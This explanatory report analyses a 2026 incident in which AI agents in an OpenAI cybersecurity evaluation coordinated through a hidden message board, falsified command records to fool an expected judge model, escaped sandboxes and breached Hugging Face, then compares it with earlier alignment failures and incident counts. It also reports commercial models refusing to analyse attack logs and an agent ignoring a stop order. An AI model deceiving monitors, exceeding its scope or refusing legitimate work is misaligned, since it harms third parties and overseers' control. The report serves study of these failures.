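Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the main message board to an agent that concluded on 8 July that its task was impossible. The agent noticed that other agents could see the names of folders it created in the package store, so it put a request for help in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July,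 about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. Submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained them and OpenAI was not using a second model to judge the agents' work. But the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they expected a second model to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

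Some agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones. Others learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran. Investigators examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found small tests of this falsification in at least 96. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. It also had others find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and recruit them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks.

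Agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs stored on its servers would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers disclose confidential files. That afternoon another agent got the servers to run its commands. By then, hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to join in.

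According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure. They went from a single worker to that level of access in less than 13 hours. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including the ones coordinating it, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

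Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open model on its own machines. It later recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the reconstruction quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

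Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November alleges that the repairs occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks.

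### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to understand the scorer. Hugging Face's investigators believed the purpose was to steal the answers, and OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions online.

The investigators used a language model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as mentioning getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as mentioning finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60 as seeking the scorer and about 30 as seeking solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might reveal both a solution and how it was scored.

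METR and Redwood's explanation seems better because agents on the message board could already calculate their flags but lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned. A worked solution would have helped with that too, but many of the agents were confident that their task had no honest solution.

The investigators had a closer view of the agents than other outsiders have had, but it was incomplete. They could not question the research model that drove the attack, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, although they stated that they had disclosed any important removals. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. Wijk and colleagues warned that Sol made errors and might even have misled them, and that it tended to adopt the point of view of the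 agents it read about.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's agents had started leaving each other notes in the package store on 12 May, during training. By 26 May, some had used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that more warning signs followed.

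| Date | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were probing the internal network and leaving messages in the store | Staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The store crashed under the agents' traffic, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access | Rebuilt the store, reported the flaw to its maker and resumed testing on 7 July |
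| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated, and found the link with Hugging Face on 20 July |

Rebuilding the store erased the message board, but agents made a new one within two days of the restart. According to OpenAI, the people in charge of incident response had not realised that the board existed or why it mattered. They had treated the episode as a software flaw, which they fixed.

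OpenAI finally learned of its part in the Hugging Face break-in through an alert about a separate incident. On 19 July, agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model. These agents had found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July.

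OpenAI has since expanded its use of software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It says the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents were very open in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this judgement after learning what to look for, and its staff did not act on an alert they received on 27 June.

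### Four causes

The incident had at least four causes, and it would probably have been much less serious if any one of them had been absent. Training had given the agents the wrong habits, the evaluation set them impossible tasks, the sandboxes did not fully contain the agents, and nobody stopped them in time.

#### Training

The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and Sol for the rest. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and some of that training took place while the unintended message board was available. OpenAI later reviewed the training runs and found that it had rewarded behaviour much like the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. In another, the agent had to give a social media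 post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time.

This kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the model. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

This is good evidence that training contributed, since OpenAI had little to gain by saying so. But all the evidence comes from OpenAI, because its agreement with METR and Redwood did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR has called for outside investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder.

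#### The evaluation

Cheating was the only way to pass the impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved, although those made up only 22% of the benchmark. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pass earns one point and an agent has no chance of passing honestly but a 2% chance if it breaks into somebody's server. If the score ignores break-ins, the expected score is 0 for stopping and 0.02 for breaking in, so an agent that maximises expected score will break in. If the agent also had a 5% chance of getting caught and losing a full point, the expected score for breaking in would be 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, and stopping would be better. The agents' score left out Hugging Face's security, the kind of omission Russell had warned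 about in 2014.

OpenAI also gave some agents enough budget to work for days, and the longer agents could work, the more likely they were to join the message board. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, so an agent that looked for help was likely to find it.

#### Isolation and detection

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the package store did, and agents found flaws in the store that its maker did not know about. OpenAI had protected the research environment against the kinds of attack it expected, and later concluded that it should not have relied on any single barrier. Detection failed because, although people saw several of the signs, OpenAI had no clear procedure for deciding what a model's misbehavior meant or who should stop the model.

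#### Which of these is an alignment failure?

The habits learned in training are an alignment failure by the test used for the parcel robot, because a more capable agent with the same habits would have broken into Hugging Face faster. The leaking sandbox and the missed alerts are failures of security and management. A better sandbox would have kept the agents in without changing what they were trying to do.

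The impossible tasks are harder to classify. ImpossibleBench deliberately used such tasks to test whether models would cheat, so the ones in ExploitGym may only have exposed a habit the agents already had. But a score that a model can raise only by breaking the rules is also a badly chosen proxy, and OpenAI had rewarded models during training for breaking rules in similarly broken tasks.

OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents also count as misaligned under Paul Christiano's narrower definition, which excludes systems that have misunderstood their operators. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and many agents acknowledged that it was not. One wrote of the attack, "outside intended scope. However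 task impossible, peers doing it."

A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried, in some cases because they saw no way to do it. When Zhong and colleagues gave OpenAI's models a way to ask for human help, cheating fell sharply, so a simple way to report an impossible task might have prevented some of this behavior.

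In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If that result holds up, customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way than agents in laboratory tests. However, developers will keep running their newest models without those safeguards to measure what the models can do.

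### Other incidents of 2026

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real targets. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some of which dated back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

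By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute used only simulated targets in a test it reported in September, so no outside organisation could have been harmed. The institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cybersecurity filters off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task by corrupting software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Sol had done so in 6.3% of runs. These figures come from test conditions and are weak evidence of how often the models would do this for a customer.

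OpenAI disclosed six more of its own incidents in September, the first disclosed under a new policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these four critical, but had not found or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

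California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had made only 27 cases public by mid-November. No court has tested the claim. IBTimes UK noted that 80 incidents would not mean 80 successful attacks, since some consisted of agents reaching the internet when they should not have. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that every large developer faces such risks and that the suit singles out one company. Anthropic's disclosure supports the claim that other developers face these risks, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI took months to find some of its own cases.

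### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

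The improvements OpenAI made that summer did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent got out of its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Five days later OpenAI announced it was pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California alleges that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October.

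OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is stronger evidence of caution than a pause of a few days, because holding back a finished product means giving up revenue. OpenAI's tests also caught the problem before customers had the model, unlike its tests of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

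In November, OpenAI announced that it would let researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce study its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models sabotage work or hide bad behaviour. This could supply the outside evidence about training that was missing from the July investigation. But Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. By then the release of GPT-6.2 Astra was in doubt, though OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents.

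### Whether the agents went rogue

Headlines about these incidents often called the agents "rogue". Critics of the word say the agents did what their developers had built them to do. OpenAI trained a model to persist and collaborate, told it to break into software, removed its filters and gave it tasks it could not complete. They argue that "rogue" suggests a rebellion and draws attention away from the company's decisions.

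Soon after the attack, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood's findings a month later supported Carreira but contradicted Fortune's claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking, since many agents had written that they were exceeding their task.

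Others, including California in its complaint, describe such events as loss of control. The July incident fits much of the usual definition, since OpenAI's instructions did not direct the agents and its sandboxes did not constrain them. OpenAI could stop the agents, and did so within about a day of the alert on 19 July, but until then it had not known that they needed stopping. The loss of control was temporary, far from the permanent loss that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

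The agents' behaviour also supports half of Russell's 2014 prediction that capable systems would acquire resources and protect themselves. They collected passwords, computing power and administrator rights that nobody had given them, but several agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs. Those agents usually agreed after concluding that their own score was already lost and that other agents could still benefit, so self-preservation mattered to them only as long as it was useful.

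People who blame OpenAI's choices and people who fear a loss of control agree on most of the facts. The agents were pursuing a passing score, OpenAI did not want them to attack anyone, and habits it had rewarded in training helped cause the attack. Neither reading requires the agents to have been malicious or to have wanted freedom. Both groups can ask OpenAI to stop rewarding break-ins and to watch its agents more closely.

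They differ mainly over how much of the problem better engineering will solve. If the agents only did what OpenAI built them to do, the company should be able to build them differently and test them more safely. The escape of 20 September gives some reason to doubt this. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's new monitoring detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before a person intervened.

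## What the cases share and where they differ

Better engineering might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but it would not have prevented every earlier failure. The table compares the six cases. Photo labels and word vectors count as one case because both faults came from the training data, but they have separate rows because their repairs had different results.

| Case | Advance | Objective | What people wanted | Who noticed | Delay | Repair | Did it last? |
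|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo labels | AlexNet, 2012 | Correct labels on average | No insulting mistakes | A user | 3 years | Google blocked the word | Yes, but the app could no longer find gorillas |
| Word vectors | word2vec, 2013 | Predicting nearby words | Depends on the use; no stereotypes in a job search | Academic researchers | 3 years | Removing the gender direction | No, much of the bias remained |
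| COMPAS | None; the score dates from 1998 | Predicting reoffending | Fairness, in two conflicting senses | Journalists | 18 years after the score appeared | Court-ordered warnings | The conflict remains |
| Racing boat | Atari agent, 2013 | Points | Finishing the race | Its developers | 3 years | Proposals only, such as human judges | Not tested on the boat |
| Flattering chatbot | ChatGPT, 2022 | Predicted approval, later also thumbs ratings | Honest, useful answers | Researchers in 2023, OpenAI after its 2025 update | 1 year; 2½ years for the update | Restoring the old version, new tests | Partly, by developers' own measures |
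| Coding models | o1, 2024 | Passing tests | Working programs | Outside evaluators | Under a year | Stricter prompts, protected tests, a way to ask for help | No, METR found more cheating in 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents | Long-running, cooperating agents, 2026 | A passing score | Attacks only on the assigned program | Hugging Face | About 2 months after training began | Isolation, monitoring, new training | Another escape in September; later changes are too recent to judge |

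The delays are approximate because they depend on which advance gets the credit. The simulated bicycle rode in circles 15 years before DeepMind's Atari agent existed.

The boat's developers caught the fault themselves by watching the boat, but outsiders found most of the others. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. By Willison's account, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Developers can miss such faults because they tend to check a system with the same kind of measure they trained it on, and the system does well by that measure.

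### Where each gap came from

In every case, the developers' target was easier to measure than what people wanted. For photo labels and word vectors, the mismatch came from the data. The photo data probably had too few pictures of Black people, and the text used for the word vectors contained many stereotypes. For COMPAS, the mismatch came from disagreement about the aim. The boat's reward did not measure progress in the race, ChatGPT's raters tended to like agreement, and a broken program could pass the coding models' tests.

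The agents' score had much the same weakness as those tests, but it was more dangerous because the agents had days to work, a shared store they could use to communicate, and a route to the internet. With that freedom to act, a flawed score could lead to a break-in at another company.

The systems also differ in how they failed. Word vectors reproduced a pattern already in the text, and COMPAS reproduced differences in criminal records. The boat, the coding models and the agents found ways to score that defeated the purpose. ChatGPT did some of both, since its reward model reproduced people's slight preference for agreement and the chatbot then learned to exploit that preference. The photo app did neither and made mistakes where it had little data.

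This affects how well a developer can anticipate the damage. Someone who studies the text can roughly predict which stereotypes the word vectors will contain. Studying how CoastRunners awards points would not have revealed the lagoon so easily, because the agent had to search for it, and a better agent might have found something stranger.

### Testing the claim that they are one problem

Researchers had grouped several of these failures together before the chatbots and agents arrived. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) described biased word associations, criminal risk scores and face analysis as "social value misalignment", and the boat as reward hacking. They treated all of these as value alignment problems, but pointed out that technical researchers had mostly imagined one person instructing one machine. A system that affects a whole society needs principles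 that the people affected can widely endorse.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) counts fairness and bias as fundamentally alignment problems, and calls badly specified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". It argues that people who design rewards face the same difficulty as people who write contracts. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Nobody can foresee every such event, and writing down all the foreseeable ones would cost too much.

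A repair for one of the six cases mostly doesn't help with the others, so in practice they are not a single problem. More photographs would have helped Google's app but not the boat, and the formula that fixed the bicycle's bonus has no bearing on COMPAS. The cases in which a system exploited its score are more closely related. Giving coding models a way to report an impossible task reduced their cheating, and it might have helped with OpenAI's agents too. OpenAI evidently saw the similarity, since it used the boat to illustrate its account of the Hugging Face attack.

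Brian Christian's thesis that fairness and safety form one project is therefore more useful for identifying what went wrong than for deciding how to fix it. Even as an account of what went wrong it is very broad, since a school that teaches only what is on the exam also has a gap between its target and its intention.

### The mechanic and the garage owner

Economists have long studied this kind of gap between a person who delegates a task, the principal, and the person who carries it out, the agent. The same terms apply when the agent is a machine. Trouble can arise when the two have different aims or when the agent knows something the principal doesn't.

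Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a garage that pays mechanics per repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, ten cars come in and six need work. At $30 a repair, an honest mechanic earns $180, while one who tells all ten customers their cars need work earns $300. If the garage owner could examine every car, she could pay only for the six necessary repairs, and the mechanic's wish for more money would do no harm. Since she can't, she may do better to pay a flat wage, even if the work goes more slowly. A strong reward for the easily measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest.

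*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) defines the value alignment problem as one that can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and the two have different objectives or different information. A third source of trouble is that a system usually has several principals who want different things. Progress on one of these needn't bring progress on the others. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a class of problems, so it makes no sense to talk of solving it once and for all, and people can only ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that.

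The coding models fit this account well. Passed tests correspond to completed repairs, and a developer can't read every program, just as the owner can't examine every car. OpenAI has since adopted something a little like the flat wage. It is expanding its use of scorers that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so a model that can't pass honestly can still get some reward.

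The mechanic wanted money before he took the job, whereas LaCroix holds that an AI agent has no values of its own, only the objectives people give it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agrees, but adds that the agent's decisions still diverge from the principal's wishes, partly because nobody can write the objective down completely.

LaCroix goes further and claims that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it stands for. That was true of the boat, but it is doubtful for newer models. OpenAI's o3, for example, could identify its plan to cheat as contrary to the user's intentions. In that respect, o3 was more like the mechanic than LaCroix's claim implies.

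*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that conventional remedies for principal-agent problems have limits when the agent is an AI system, and that new technical and legal infrastructure is needed. Dismissal, a conventional remedy with human employees, would probably have had little effect on the agents that agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs.

COMPAS fits the account less easily. LaCroix does identify the parties, since the framework's principals include the people a system affects as well as those who build and use it. But "principal" is an odd word for a defendant, who never asked the software to do anything. The conflict also doesn't depend on delegation, since even a well-meaning judge who estimated the risks herself would face it.

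### What the repairs changed

Several repairs removed a symptom. Google blocked a word, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed one direction from the word vectors, and OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o. The Wisconsin court added warnings for judges to read with a COMPAS score but did not change the score.

Changing the objective is harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered whether to reward a photo-tagging program also for wider results, such as advertising revenue or avoiding bad publicity, since Google's "gorillas" label had probably hurt the company on such measures. Economists call the equivalent "selling the firm to the agent", because an owner gains or loses from everything that affects the business. This approach seems unlikely to have worked for Google Photos, because revenue is another proxy, and one insulting label among a billion photographs would hardly affect it until somebody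 complained in public.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more hope in the rules outside a contract. A mover who is paid by the box will walk around a vase, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that law and custom forbid breaking it and that she could lose money or her reputation if she did. They conjectured that any robust solution to the alignment problem would need to draw on outside rules in a similar way.

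Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so they could recognise the unwritten rule as the mover does, but their score did not penalise them for breaking it. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent mistook for authorisation. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This training and the new scorers change the objective and could carry over to other tasks, but it is unknown whether they will work on more capable models. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

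A fix is more likely to help in other cases if it doesn't depend on knowing exactly what went wrong last time. Blocking the label "gorilla" doesn't prevent other insulting labels, but any company that classifies faces can report its error rates separately for each group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

LaCroix doubts that alignment can be measured when the aim is complex. He argues that if anyone had a reliable measure of the gap between an aim and its proxy, they could use it to design a better proxy. This seems too strong, because a check can take too much work to use in training and still be good enough for an audit. METR's staff can often tell from the record of a model's work that it cheated, but they couldn't read the record of every attempt in a training run.

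Containment should also carry over, since it doesn't require a developer to know what a model will try to do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI now trains research models without live internet access and automatically pauses the work if one gets online. The company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI did not claim its sandboxes were impossible to breach, and the model that escaped in September exploited a configuration error.

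*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a trade-off in setting such limits: giving an agent more freedom saves people the work of reviewing its actions but increases the losses when it goes wrong. A company that wants agents to work unattended for days will be tempted to loosen the limits again.

### Whether better engineering would have been enough

Good engineering practice would have been enough to prevent the boat's failure, since its developers could have rewarded it for finishing the race. Testing the photo app on many more pictures of Black people would probably have exposed its error before release, though no test could guarantee that the app would never repeat it.

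Better engineering could not have settled the dispute over COMPAS. An engineer can calculate how much of one kind of fairness a county gives up to get more of the other, but someone with public authority has to choose between them. Someone also has to decide which associations in word vectors count as prejudice for a particular use.

Testing for sycophancy or giving more weight to the doubts of OpenAI's own staff would probably have stopped ChatGPT's flattering update. Neither would have changed people's tendency to reward agreement, so milder flattery would have remained. Protected tests and a way to ask for help would have prevented much, but not all, of the coding models' cheating.

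California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" at OpenAI that puts growth and speed before safety, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. There is good evidence of poor practice, whatever its cause. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

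Even the earliest relevant activity began with a faulty task. On 8 May an agent in training, which had no internet access, received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to fetch the files through the package store, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent left the first request for help.

Other companies' incidents look more like ordinary mistakes in setting up a test. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm made the error. A model told to attack a simulated company might mistake a real one for part of the exercise, and in that case a correct setup would have prevented the harm.

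OpenAI's agents, by contrast, worked around existing restrictions. Better isolation and a quicker response would probably have protected Hugging Face in July, but the model would have kept the habits OpenAI had rewarded in training.

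## Whether more capable systems fail more

The six cases do not show whether AI systems fail more as they become more capable, even though the break-in at Hugging Face did far more harm than a burning boat in a video game. All six became well known because something went wrong, so they are not evidence of how often AI systems work as intended.

A fair test would also count advances that were not followed by a notable failure. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by doing what DeepMind wanted, and nothing like the "gorillas" label followed AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The test would also have to include failures that did not follow a breakthrough, such as COMPAS.

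Coincidence could explain some of the pairings. Leaving out COMPAS, the failures came about two months to three years after the advance. If notable failures happened at random, once every two years on average and independently of advances, the chance of at least one in the three years after any given advance would be 1 − e^(−3/2), or 78%. A writer looking for a failure to pair with each breakthrough would therefore usually find one. The pairing is more convincing when the failure came from the same technology, as with Google's photo app, but a successful technology also has more users, who will run into more failures of every kind.

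Famous systems also attract more scrutiny. Anyone could download Google's word vectors and search them for stereotypes, and hundreds of millions of people could notice when ChatGPT began to flatter them. Journalists report failures like these, but not the times a chatbot gives someone a candid answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how far a count of incidents can mislead:

| | First year | Second year |
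|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a chatbot | 100 million | 500 million |
| Serious failures per million conversations | 1 | 0.6 |
| Serious failures | 100 | 300 |
| Share that journalists report | 10% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 60 |

Serious failures triple and reported incidents rise sixfold, even though each conversation is 40% less likely to go wrong. A regulator worried about total harm should care about the 300 serious failures, but judging whether better systems are worse aligned requires the failure rate per conversation, and nobody publishes a good estimate of that.

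### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The yearly total was below 100 until 2022. The database accepts cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and human editors check each submission. Stanford HAI warns that this process favours English-language media and highly visible events.

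Most of the recent growth has little to do with alignment. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reported that Cybernews researchers found faked voices, videos or images of people in 179 of the 346 entries in an earlier version of the 2025 list. When a swindler clones a daughter's voice to get money from her mother, the software does what he wants, so it is aligned under Paul Christiano's definition.

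The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the database's entries, labels 51% of them as intentionally caused. The repository also finds that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. The number of such failures could still have risen. If they went from 40 out of 80 incidents to 80 out of 320, for example, their number would double while their share halved.

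The counts also depend on how the editors spend their time. The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, up from 108 and 109 in the two previous quarters. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some of the new entries came from working through older reports. Fake videos around Kosovo's election had led him to search for earlier incidents there that the international press had missed, which produced a cluster of entries for Kosovo. Atherton cautions against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

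Only 11 of the 148 entries are in his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those concern criminals using AI. In one that does look like misalignment, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, and carried on when she told it to stop.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts far more incidents. Its monitor recorded 435 in January 2026, the highest monthly figure in Stanford HAI's chart. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't is a hazard. Language models apply these definitions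 to news from around the world, and the OECD does not verify the stories.

By mid-September 2026 the monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards, and by early December OECD listed about 19,500. Some of the hazards are only warnings. OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's website, has an entry for a speech by China's minister of state security about foreign spies using AI, and two entries, both dated 12 September, for the call by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to slow down AI development. Public debate about AI risk can therefore raise the total even when nothing has gone wrong.

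The OECD says that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a research conference talk about the OECD's monitor, called the rate stable. Neither result supports the idea that incidents are growing faster than everything else in AI. But the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much AI is used, and a boom in articles about data centres and share prices would lower the incident share without making any system safer.

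Surveys of companies don't depend on news coverage. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, but the share of those organisations that had three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The companies were probably also using AI more, so here too the rate of incidents per use could have stayed constant or fallen.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which started with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, keeps the closest thing to a public count of misalignment. It collects posts on X in which users describe AI systems deceiving them or working around their instructions. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, a Croatian article based on the Guardian's reporting, says the Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. In one case, an agent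 trying to get its user into a gym class removed another member from the waiting list. It apologised but could not put the person back.

Most of these cases caused no serious harm, and most of the reports came from programmers who use AI at work. Also in July, Hugging Face announced its break-in, and the announcement may have prompted more people to post about their own agents.

New disclosure rules also raise the number of reported incidents. OpenAI disclosed six at once in September when it introduced a framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Public totals still leave out most of what the laboratories see. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. If the companies publish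 more of these, the count will rise steeply because of better reporting.

### Experiments that vary capability

An experimenter can hold the objective fixed and change only the system's capability, which is impossible with a database. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic response, then varied the size of the agent's neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the accuracy of its observations. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned more of the flawed reward but scored lower on the true one, and in four of those five cases the decline was abrupt.

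In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten cars are on the motorway and two are on the slip road. If the two merge, all twelve slow to 45 miles an hour. If the agent parks one of its cars across the slip road, the ten motorway cars travel at 60 and the other two are stuck, so the average is 50. Parking earns the higher reward, even though two cars never finish their journeys. Smaller networks let the cars merge, but networks above a certain size learned to block them.

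This is the parcel robot's problem reproduced in a simulation, and OpenAI found a similar rise and fall in quality in its experiments on reward models. The abrupt cases are more troubling because a developer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. The study does not show how common such flaws are, since the researchers deliberately wrote flawed rewards. Even then, four of the nine rewards did not produce the effect.

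Ian McKenzie and colleagues offered cash prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse, a pattern they called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (2023) reports that they received 99 entries and gave awards to 11. One winning task asks the model to finish a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models had memorised the saying more thoroughly and were more likely to write "fonder".

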